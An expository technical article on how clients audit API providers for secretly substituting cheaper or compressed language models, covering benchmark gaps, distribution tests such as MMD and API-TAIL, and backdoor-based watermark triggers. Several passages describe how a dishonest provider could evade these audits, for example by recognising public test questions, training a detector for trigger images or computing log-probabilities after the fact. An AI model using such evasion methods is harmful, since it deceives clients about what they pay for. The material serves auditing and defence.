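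Azure would have been a suspect under the rule of Canim and colleagues. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the client's request for high reasoning effort and used medium for every request. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. CompactifAI's score had a different explanation, which is that the company openly sells highly compressed models, although it claims that they keep their original accuracy. Neither case was a secret substitution, and a client could not have determined from the scores alone which of the two hosts had altered the model.

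Newer data come from OpenRouter, which publishes benchmark scores for each host on its marketplace. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, reproduces the results for one release of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026. DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on the airline tasks of TAU-Bench, which test tool calling. DigitalOcean scored 75.3% and 58.4%, although it should have been using the same weights. Moustafa, who runs a messaging assistant on such models, argues that a 20-point difference in tool calling is not noise.

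All 31 other hosts scored below DeepSeek on both tests, and most were 5 to 7 points behind on tool calling. It is unlikely that 31 hosts separately committed fraud of about the same size. DeepSeek may run its model more carefully than the hosts do, or the hosts may use software with the same fault. In either case, the supplier's own service is a strict reference, and a client who rejected any host more than 3 points below it would have rejected nearly every host on the list.

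Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by making its own reference. It downloads the official weights and runs them at the precision and with the setup that the developer recommends. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 endpoints, serving six open models, with references of this kind. The tests took place between 8 October and 4 November 2026 and consisted of:

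- 500 tool-calling tasks, each run three times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, each asked ten times
- 25 questions about documents of around 100,000 tokens, each asked 25 times

The index expresses each result as a percentage of the reference's and averages the three. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its entire 95% confidence interval lies under 100. By this rule, 24 of the 103 endpoints fell short. If every endpoint had been faithful, two or three would have fallen short by chance, so most of the 24 shortfalls are probably real. The rule also misses some real shortfalls, because the intervals extend an average of about 4.3 points either way. At that width, an endpoint that has truly lost 4 points passes more than half the time.

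Artificial Analysis could explain nearly all the shortfalls without supposing that a host had swapped the model. Some hosts cut answers off too early. One host of GLM-5.3 capped its answers at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 63.6% for the reference, because the model hit the cap before it finished reasoning. Other hosts mangled tool calls, for example by returning a booking number as a number when the tool expected text. Some endpoints reasoned about 30% less than the reference at the same settings, and the cause can't be determined from the results. One endpoint scored low on two of the tests with no visible cause.

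Compression affected scores less than one might expect. All three hosts that served GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights were in line with an 8-bit reference, with scores from 97.2 to 104.2. This fits the results of Cai and colleagues. The compression may have done no harm, or the harm may have been too small for the index to measure.

### Choosing the questions

A benchmark can reveal only the faults that affect answers to its questions. In the Artificial Analysis tests, two hosts of Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta, scored about 50% on tool calling, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but came within 2 points of it on the other two tests. A client who tested them only with science questions would have passed both. On OpenRouter's list, by contrast, Sail Research scored a respectable 75.2% on tool calling but only 70.8% on GPQA Diamond. Clients should therefore choose tests that match how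 they use the model. A company that uses one to book flights, for example, should test tool calls first.

The most useful questions for detecting a cheaper model are ones that the genuine model usually gets right and the substitute usually gets wrong. Questions that are easy for both, or impossible for both, add cost without widening the gap between their scores. Long reasoning problems often separate a large model from a small one, and they also expose early cut-offs and compression damage. However, scores on these problems also change with legitimate differences in settings, as the Azure episode showed, and each answer may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

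A client can select questions by trying them beforehand on the genuine model and a likely substitute. It should then put the chosen questions to the supplier again for the comparison. Some will have been chosen because the genuine model guessed correctly once, and its score on those will fall the next time. If the client used the earlier score as the reference, an honest supplier would appear to fall short.

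Collecting fresh answers from both sides also protects against faults in the marking. In its latest version, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for two of its 25 long-document questions and changed the language model that judges whether an answer is right. It warns that the new scores on that test are not directly comparable with the old ones. A client who compared a host's score today with one published before the change could mistake the effect of the new marking for a change in the model. If both sides answer at the same time and the client marks them in the same way, a wrong key affects both about equally, and mostly just makes that question less useful for comparing them.

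When benchmark questions are public, a provider can also recognise them and reserve the genuine model for answering them, as described earlier. Every supplier's check described above has this weakness, since each uses at least some published prompts.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set used to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones, as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* explains. A client could test a provider the same way, by mixing public questions with unpublished ones of similar difficulty. If the provider matches the supplier on the public questions but scores lower on the private ones, special treatment of known questions is a plausible explanation.

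However, the private set has to be large enough to show the gap, and someone has to write the questions and establish the right answers. Preparing the 380 questions in the paired example would take a lot of work for a specialised subject, and they would stay private for only one audit. A client with its own records, such as past support requests with known outcomes, can get new questions with less work, and those questions will also resemble its normal traffic.

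## Comparing the answers themselves

A benchmark records only whether each answer was right. Suppose two models solve every problem in a test, but one begins 80% of its answers with "The" and the other 50%. Their scores are identical, but a client who compared first words would need only about 28 answers from each model to tell them apart, according to the sample-size formula for benchmarks.

Wrong answers can also reveal differences between models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared Perplexity's service for Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-bit copy of the model on a set of programming tasks. Both solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, but Perplexity's service returned faulty code and the 4-bit copy returned gibberish. This kind of comparison needs no answer key, so a client can use prompts from its own work, such as documents to summarise.

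### Exact matches

The seeded comparison of Canim and colleagues is the strictest. Two copies of the model that start from the same seed should give identical answers, so the provider is very probably honest if every pair of answers matches and is a fraud if any pair differs.

If this test worked, it would never fail an honest provider, and it would almost always catch one that answers one request in eight with another model. Assuming the other model's answers never match the genuine model's, such a provider passes a 50-request test only if all 50 requests go to the genuine model, which has a probability of 0.875⁵⁰, or about 0.1%.

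Cai and colleagues tried exact matching on language models at temperature 0. At this setting, also called greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the seed shouldn't matter. They sent the same 100 prompts to local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and to commercial services hosting those models. The outputs never matched exactly, so under the 2019 rule every service would count as fraudulent. Cai and colleagues had no independent proof that the services were honest, but they attribute the mismatches to ordinary differences in hardware and software, and experiments on controlled machines support that explanation.

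### Why honest copies disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

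A language model adds up a huge number of values for every token, and the graphics processors divide this work into partial sums. How they divide it depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is how many requests the server handles together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why services give varying answers even at temperature 0. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab identifies changes in server load as the main cause, because they change the batch size. This differs from a popular theory that the answers vary because parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order.

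The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a customer cannot choose which other requests are in that batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draw, and rounding has already changed the scores used in the draw.

These changes are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. At temperature 0, the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", so the rest of each answer was generated from different text.

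Yuan and colleagues measured how results varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model running in BF16 at temperature 0, the standard deviation was 9 points for the score on the 2024 AIME and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both fell to zero with 32-bit arithmetic, though a little variation remained on other tests. A host could use 32-bit arithmetic, but it takes more memory or computation, and a client can't enforce it.

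### Allowing for rounding

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared seed but does not require identical answers. The provider generates an answer with a seed that the client knows. The client then runs that text through a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token the seed should have selected given the text so far. The client does not generate its own answer because the two answers could diverge after the first near-tie between tokens.

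The sampling software in question adds a random number to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, and the temperature T scales them. The client then measures how far the provider's token fell short:

shortfall = (score + T × noise of the expected token) − (score + T × noise of the provider's token)

The shortfall is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding has flipped a near-tie, and large if the provider's token should not have been close to being chosen. The client caps extreme values, averages over many tokens and compares the result with runs on hardware it considers acceptable.

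In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit copies from the genuine models almost perfectly. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different processors. For one model, the hardware differences partly hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The full method requires the provider to use the shared seed and a known sampling method. At temperature 0 the noise term disappears, so a client can test any host of an openly published model without a shared seed, as long as the host applies the temperature setting. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small study of companies hosting Llama-3.1-8B.

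### Comparing two samples

A client that cannot control the seed can test whether two sets of answers seem to come from the same source. In Model Equality Testing, it chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from the reference channel and from the provider. It then needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

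k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The statistic that combines these scores is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k within the reference answers + average k within the provider's answers − 2 × average k between the two sets

If both sets come from the same source, an answer should resemble the other set as much as its own, and the MMD should be near zero. Suppose the genuine model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the substitute is evenly split. Two genuine answers agree 68% of the time, two substitute answers agree 50% of the time, and a genuine answer agrees with a substitute answer 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

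Wang and colleagues use the same statistic for tool choices, counting two choices as similar only if the model picked the same tool for the same prompt. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the two sides' frequencies. In the yes-or-no example, this is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

Samples vary, so an honest provider's MMD won't be exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large it could be by chance. The client pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the provider is honest, the original split should look like one of the random ones. The client flags the provider if fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original.

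The kernel is deliberately crude and compares answers position by position, so it misses some differences. If one model writes "red apple" or "green pear" equally often, and another writes "red pear" or "green apple" equally often, each position has the same mix of words and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried counting only identical answers. With enough answers, this would detect any difference, but two 50-token answers so rarely match that a small sample may contain no matches. Comparing by position works with far fewer answers.

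The kernel can also exaggerate trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider hosting Mistral-7B dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one place. The test flagged that provider every time. When they restored the space, the test flagged the provider 21% of the time.

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. They also compared 13 different models, including five closed models from OpenAI. Power was 100% for every swap except those within the Llama family. It was 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, an obvious pair for a provider to swap to save money.

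Model Equality Testing needs only answers from the reference model, so a client can collect them through an account with the supplier, even if the model is closed. The test can compare characters, so the client doesn't need to know how the model divides text into tokens.

### An audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. They accepted two versions as genuine, one running at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit with a single set of prompts cost a dollar or less.

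The test measures a difference but doesn't identify its cause. Perplexity's Llama-3-8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied than the reference answers. Either a changed decoding setting or a changed model could have caused that.

Together AI told customers that it used quantization, but all its endpoints passed the test. The test may have been too weak to detect the quantization, or the quantization may have changed the answers very little. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies learned of the work before publication.

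### When only some answers are substituted

Model Equality Testing loses power quickly when a provider uses another model for only some of its answers. If the provider substitutes a share ρ of its answers, the distance between its blend and the genuine model is ρ times what it would be under full substitution. The MMD is the square of that distance, so it shrinks by a factor of ρ². In the yes-or-no example, substituting every answer gives an MMD of 0.18, but substituting one in five gives 0.0072, while the chance variation stays about the same.

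Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the originals. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copies, the test's power fell to about 5%. Since they had set the false-alarm rate at 5%, the test flagged a cheating provider about as often as an honest one.

For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power, although three of their five models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. That median also includes 4-bit copies and watermarked text, so the two results are not directly comparable.

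### Ranking one answer among many

Model Equality Testing also needs repeated answers to the same prompt, and a provider might notice the repeated requests. In the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, the client sends each prompt to the provider once and generates 100 answers to it with a local copy of the genuine model. The client then finds each token's rank in the local copy's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of these ranks over the answer.

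If the provider's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100 local answers, its position is 0.63. For an honest provider every position is equally likely, so positions from 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues used real conversations as prompts and averaged their test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. The average was 39% against a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 21% for Model Equality Testing. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. They did not try the test against a provider that knew the method and could send the genuine model any prompt likely to produce a telltale rank.

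### Many honest ways to serve a model

A null hypothesis is composite when it covers several possibilities, such as the different ways an honest provider might run a model. The client then flags the provider only if the answers are implausible under all of them. Gao and colleagues allowed two configurations, while *API-TAIL* allows 16 to 19, including several temperatures, a default system prompt and repetition penalties.

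A broad null hypothesis can make a test useless, because changing the temperature may shift the answers more than taking 10% of them from a substitute model does. *API-TAIL* adapted both Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to its list of configurations. With 200 short answers and 10% substitution, the power of both tests fell to zero.

TokenRhythm compared its own method with competing ones, and its main comparison gave Model Equality Testing only two answers per prompt, where Gao and colleagues had used ten. In a separate check on the Qwen model with ten answers per prompt and 11 configurations, Model Equality Testing still had zero power, even with a quarter of the answers substituted.

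*API-TAIL*'s list also includes 4-bit copies of the model, so a client who objects to them would have to remove them and recalculate the threshold.

### How *API-TAIL* works

*API-TAIL* relies on the fact that an honest setting such as temperature changes all the answers together, whereas a provider that substitutes another model for some requests inserts individual answers that look odd beside the rest. The client sends N different prompts, receives one answer to each, and runs the answers through a local copy of the claimed model. The client then takes four steps.

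**1. Score each answer.** A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the local copy gave it. Unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The client also calculates the surprisal it should expect at each position if the genuine model had chosen the token. For the whole answer, the standardized score is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at every position the genuine model gives one token an 80% chance and another 20%. It would pick the less likely token about six times. An answer with 13 of the less likely tokens has a z-score of 3.2, and the genuine model would rarely produce such an answer.

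**2. Align the temperature.** The client recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero. If an honest provider ran the model at a higher temperature than requested, this removes most of the shift. A few substituted answers barely change the estimate. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, substituting 10% of them raised it only from 0.50 to 0.57.

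Maximum likelihood, a more conventional estimate, gives more weight to answers whose total surprisal naturally varies more. It produced almost the same temperatures in TokenRhythm's tests, but under penalties or a default system prompt, it gave high scores to a larger number of honest answers. The thresholds therefore had to be higher, and power fell in three of the four main comparisons.

**3. Count the tail.** The client counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

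**4. Compare the count with a threshold.** Before the audit, the client generates answers with the genuine model under every legitimate configuration and simulates many honest audits. For each configuration, it finds the count that only 5% of those audits exceed. The client uses the highest of these counts as the threshold and flags a provider whose count exceeds it.

With 200 requests, the thresholds in the main comparisons were between 5 and 8. A provider substituting 10% of its answers would insert about 20 from the other model. Detecting this would require roughly a third of those 20 to look clearly unlike the genuine model's answers.

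### What *API-TAIL* catches

TokenRhythm chose the 26 honest endpoints using their published details and a short check that they respected the temperature setting. False alarms on these endpoints stayed at or below 6.9%. It simulated dishonest providers by mixing real answers from six substitute models with genuine answers generated locally. The table shows how often the test caught 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

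| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
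| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. Models from other families were easy to detect. Even at 5% substitution, the test detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash between 56% and 96% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

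All three failures involved Qwen3.6-27B, the claimed model's predecessor, and the test almost never flagged the long answers it gave on its developer's platform. *API-TAIL* counts only answers that are too surprising, so a substitute adds nothing to the count if the genuine model could plausibly have written its text. Sending more requests doesn't help if none of the extra answers are surprising enough to count.

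### Tests that need the weights

*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, because the client has to calculate a probability for every token in text that the model may not have written. A client buying access to a closed model cannot run the test, but the supplier could. The client would have to share only its prompts and the provider's answers, and the supplier could return the count and the threshold without revealing anything about its weights. The supplier would also know which settings its own API permits, so it might need a shorter list of legitimate configurations when testing a reseller that only forwards requests.

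Some tests use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some services return with their text. They carry much more information than text alone, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. However, when the researchers ran the same model with different software and processors, the log-probabilities differed slightly, especially in the first few tokens.

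They also say that the method cannot work for closed models, because the client needs full access to the reference model. This is too strict if the supplier's API returns log-probabilities, because a client could compare them with the provider's for the first token, and for later tokens as long as the two answers remain identical. But official APIs typically report probabilities only for text they have just generated, so the client can't use them to score the rest of the provider's answer once the two differ.

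They also report only a few probabilities per position. Of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the most, reporting probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while four gave none. Even 20 is too few for *API-TAIL* on long answers. When TokenRhythm restricted its calculation to the top 20, power against the third-party copy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 69% to 8%. On short answers, the restriction made no difference.

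The provider can also withhold log-probabilities or compute them after the fact. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could write an answer by any method, run the finished text through the genuine model, and report the resulting log-probabilities. These would be correct for the text, even though the genuine model had not written it. Scoring a finished text also costs the host less than generating one, since the model can process all the tokens at once. A reseller without the weights would find this harder, because it would need a supplier willing to score text that someone else had written.

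## Watermarks read through secret test inputs

Comparing answers requires a reference channel, and often many answers from it. A supplier can spare the client this work by training its model in advance to give prearranged answers to secret trigger inputs. Researchers developed this technique to help owners prove that someone has taken their model, so a client who wants to catch substitution has to interpret the results differently.

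### Training in the answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, set out the basic scheme for image classifiers. It uses a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that only particular inputs set off. Attackers use backdoors to cause mistakes, such as reading a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. Adi and colleagues use one as a signature, in three steps:

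1. **Generate the key.** The owner picks a set of trigger inputs and gives each a wrong label. It keeps these pairs secret but publishes a commitment to each one, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents the owner cannot swap later.
2. **Mark the model.** The owner trains the model on the triggers together with the ordinary data.
3. **Verify.** The owner opens the envelopes, shows that the labels really are wrong, and sends the triggers to the suspect model. The mark counts as present if nearly all the answers match.

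Any classifier gives some label to a meaningless image, so a dishonest owner could query a rival's model and then declare its answers to be the mark. Publishing dated envelopes beforehand prevents this. In a client's audit, the envelopes would protect an honest provider, who could check that the supplier had chosen the triggers in advance.

Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images as triggers and chose a label for each at random. They tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels:

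| Data set | Model | Prearranged answers to triggers | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 7% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked during training | 100% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked during training | 100% | 73.7% |

The mark was clearly detectable and barely reduced the model's accuracy. An unmarked model matches a prearranged label only by chance, at a rate of roughly one divided by the number of labels.

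Each test uses up some triggers, because the provider can retrain on them afterwards. A supplier with 100 triggers that sends 20 per audit has enough for five audits. Since the images are unrelated and their labels random, a provider who has seen 20 learns nothing about the other 80. But adding more and more triggers would eventually harm the model's accuracy. Adi and colleagues also sketch a protocol that would allow unlimited proofs, but it requires both sides to have the model, and the client in a black-box audit does not.

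### Hiding a message in an ordinary image

The steganographic test of Canim and colleagues would give clients an endless supply of triggers. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. The test adapts a 2017 design by Shumeet Baluja for hiding one image in another, with three neural networks that the supplier trains as one:

- The preparation network encodes a secret message image so that its information can be spread across another image, called the cover.
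- The hiding network combines the encoded message with the cover. Its output, the container, should look like the cover.
- The revealing network recovers the message from the container. It also serves as the supplier's classifier and has an extra label, "message", alongside the ordinary ones.

The supplier keeps the revealing network and publishes the other two, along with some sample messages. The client runs the two public networks on covers it chooses, mixes the resulting containers with ordinary images, and sends them all to the provider. A cheaper substitute classifier would label a container made from a photograph of a cheetah as "cheetah", so if most of the containers come back labelled "message", the provider is probably using the supplier's model.

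Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖c − c′‖ + β‖s − s′‖

Here c is the cover, c′ the container, s the secret message and s′ the recovered message. The double bars denote the distance between two images, and β sets the weight of message errors relative to visible changes to the cover. The formula has no term for correct labels, on either ordinary images or containers, so the supplier would have to add one.

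Canim and colleagues assume that the provider cannot build a model that tells containers from ordinary images using less compute. They do not test this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Because the hiding network is public, the provider can make as many containers as it likes and train a detector on them. The detector has an easier task than the revealing network, since it only has to detect whether a message is present. It can miss a few, because the client requires only that most containers get the right label. The provider can then answer "message" whenever the detector flags an image and use its low-compute classifier for everything else.

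The loss offers little protection against this. It keeps each container close to its cover, but a faint pattern repeated in every container may add very little distance and still be easy for a trained network to find. The supplier could make the pattern fainter by training the hiding network against a detector, but could not remove it completely, because the supplier's own revealing network has to recognise containers. That network is itself a detector, so the assumption can only be that building any detector takes more effort than it is worth.

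Test inputs are not always easy to detect. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out leaked *PublicCheck* images, and the classifiers did no better than chance. However, those images contain no message and only have to lie near a boundary between labels, so they need not share a pattern that a detector could learn.

A supplier could instead keep the hiding network private and hand out finished containers. The provider would then see only the containers in its incoming traffic, without knowing which images were containers. However, the client would need the supplier's help to prepare each audit.

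### Present at all, or present every time?

An owner checking whether a suspect model contains the owner's mark at all mainly has to avoid accusing an unrelated model, so a fairly low number of hits can count as proof. A client wants to know whether the mark appears every time, because each time it is missing, another model could have handled the request.

Suppose an owner tests a classifier with 10 labels on 20 triggers and requires at least 10 prearranged answers. The genuine model gives the prearranged answer 95% of the time, and an unmarked model does so 10% of the time by luck. An unmarked model then has about a 7 in a million chance of passing, so the owner can be very confident in a positive result.

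Suppose a provider sends half its requests, chosen at random, to an unmarked model. Its hit rate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%, and it reaches 10 hits about two times in three. In those cases, an owner would rightly conclude that the provider has the marked model, but a client using the same threshold would miss the substitution.

The client therefore needs a much higher bar. The table shows how often different rules flag the provider:

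| Rule | Honest provider | 1 request in 10 substituted | Half substituted | All substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 triggers, flag below 10 hits | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 20 triggers, flag below 17 hits | 1.6% | 28% | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 triggers, flag below 90 hits | 1.1% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the bar at 17, the client catches nearly every provider that substitutes half its traffic, but misses most of those that substitute a tenth. It can catch these with 100 triggers, but one audit would then use up Adi and colleagues' whole trigger set.

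A more reliable mark also helps. If the genuine model always gives the prearranged answer, as it did in Adi and colleagues' experiments, the client can flag a provider after a single miss without accusing an honest one. Twenty triggers would then give the client an 85% chance of catching a provider that uses an unmarked model for 10% of requests. The number of labels matters much less to a client than to an owner. Using 100 labels instead of 10 reduces an unmarked model's chance matches, but it would lower this provider's overall hit rate by less than one percentage point.

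A high hit rate is harder to maintain with language models. Using an unusual phrase as the prearranged answer practically eliminates lucky hits, but the model has to get every token right. Suppose the phrase has ten tokens, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the right token a 99.5% chance at each step and one rival token the remaining 0.5%. The whole phrase then comes out correctly 95% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the chance falls to about 93% for each token and about 50% for the whole phrase. An honest provider running at a temperature of 2 would therefore have nearly the same hit rate as one running at 1 that substitutes another model for half its traffic. The supplier has to measure the hit rate at every setting it permits, and the client has to base its passing threshold on the lowest rate.

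All these calculations assume that the provider does not recognise the triggers.

### Marks that survive alteration

Owners want a mark that a thief cannot remove, so Adi and colleagues tested theirs by retraining marked models. To simulate a determined attacker, they used as many training examples and as many passes through them as in the original training. Marks planted during the original training largely survived. Marks added to a finished model were easier to remove, and on CIFAR-100 most of the mark disappeared when they replaced the model's output layer and retrained the whole network.

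They also planted a second set of triggers in a model that already had one. After further retraining, the new mark faded while the old one remained. This is useful when two people both claim to own the model.

A provider can retrain the genuine model, change its behaviour, and still pass the client's watermark test. A perfect score on the triggers shows only that the model descends from the marked one.

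Some robust marks are also meant to survive model stealing, in which an attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a new one on the answers. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier marks often disappear in this process because the attacker's queries resemble ordinary data and the triggers do not, so the new model never learns the answers to the triggers.

They therefore build triggers from ordinary images. They choose four classes that together represent the range of the data, shrink an image from each to a quarter of its size, and combine the four into one picture. They label the picture with the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability. They keep only the triggers that work on both the marked model and a simulated stolen copy but fail on an unmarked model.

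On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, the marked model gave the prearranged answer to every trigger, and an unmarked model gave it to none. The mark lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers had removed triggers that an unmarked model answered in the prearranged way, which makes the unmarked model's score of zero less impressive.

Yang and colleagues designed and tested *DeepTracer* to prove ownership, and its filter would work against a client who wants to catch a substituted model. The filter keeps a trigger only if a simulated stolen copy gives the prearranged answer. For ImageNet, a large image collection, one of the protected models was a 50-layer network called ResNet50, and the simulated copy was an 18-layer one, ResNet18. A provider that trained its own cheap imitation in a similar way and sold it as the original could therefore pass the client's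 test.

### Inputs near a boundary

By contrast, a fragile watermark is designed to react to even a small change in the model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes nearly 20 schemes, mostly for image classifiers. Many of them leave the original model as it is and search for inputs whose answers change easily when the model is altered, so they are similar to fingerprints.

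Suppose a classifier gives one image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. If someone alters the model and the chances become 89% and 11%, the label is still "cat". If another image starts at 50.2% for "cat" and 49.8% for "dog", the same shift of one percentage point changes its label to "dog". This second image lies close to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to the other.

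A search can also look for inputs whose probabilities move unusually far when the weights change. This is the idea behind sensitive samples, which He and colleagues introduced in work published in 2019. According to the survey, they began with an approximation for a small change to the weights:

f(W + Δ, x) ≈ f(W, x) + (∂f/∂W) · Δ

Here f is the model's output for one label, W the weights, Δ the change to them, and x the input. The derivative ∂f/∂W measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, and the search adjusts x to make it as large as possible. He and colleagues then chose a group of samples that together activate as many of the network's neurons as possible, because changing a weight attached to an inactive neuron may not affect the output. Making the samples requires access to the weights, but anyone can then send them as ordinary queries.

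Later schemes combine the two approaches. One makes pairs of images on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary, so if the boundary moves in either direction, the label of one image changes.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, push ordinary images towards the boundary by making the model as undecided as possible. They measure how unevenly the model divides its probability among the labels:

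D = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i and p̄ is the average probability. D is zero when every label is equally likely. The method changes the pixels slightly to reduce D, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. For small colour photographs, the result looks almost identical to the original.

To test sensitivity, Yin and colleagues altered models in two ways. They retrained them very gently, and they added random noise to every weight. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after the mildest version of each:

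| Data set | Retraining: fragile inputs | Retraining: ordinary images | Size of noise | Noise: fragile inputs | Noise: ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 74% | 0.06% | 0.0001 | 82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 1.21% | 0.0001 | 70% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 4.91% | 0.001 | 56% | 2.12% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 50% | 2.90% | 0.0001 | 22% | 1.47% |

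The fragile inputs were far more sensitive than ordinary images, but their sensitivity varied. If an alteration has a 70% chance of changing the model's output on each input, independently of the others, five inputs will reveal it 99.8% of the time. If the chance is 22%, five inputs will reveal it only 71% of the time, and the client needs about 20 to reach 99%.

Yin and colleagues call their method "black-box" because it uses only the model's output probabilities, but its formula also requires the gradient of D, which measures how D responds to each pixel. Calculating the gradient normally requires access to the weights, so an outsider would have to estimate it from many queries. The method also needs a probability for every label, while many services return only the most likely one.

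### Finding the boundary from labels alone

*PublicCheck* can make its test images from labels alone. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Changing the code slightly and decoding it again produces a natural-looking variation, perhaps with a different texture or colour tone. The method then works as follows:

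1. It encodes an ordinary image and searches for the smallest change to the code that makes the genuine model give a different label.
2. It makes random changes of about that size, which produce images on both sides of the boundary.
3. It discards images that look too different from ordinary ones of the same class.
4. It records the genuine model's labels for the remaining images.

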